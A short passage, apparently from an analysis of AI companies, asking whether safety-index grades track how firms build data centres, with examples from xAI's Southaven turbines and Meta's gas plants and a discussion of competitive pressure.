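This test can also miss competitive pressure. If a race makes every firm a little less careful, their ranking may not change, and the correlation would then look the same as if there were no race. The pledges that four firms weakened are better evidence about competitive pressure, because they show a change over time at companies that behaved differently when building data centres.

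Changes at individual firms over time don't support a link between safety grades and how firms build either. Between the two editions of the index, xAI's grade fell from D to F while its unpermitted fleet at Southaven grew from at least 18 turbines to 57, as we would expect if both had the same cause. But xAI also stopped answering the survey, which may have lowered its grade. Over the same months, Meta's grade rose from D to D+ while it was building gas plants.
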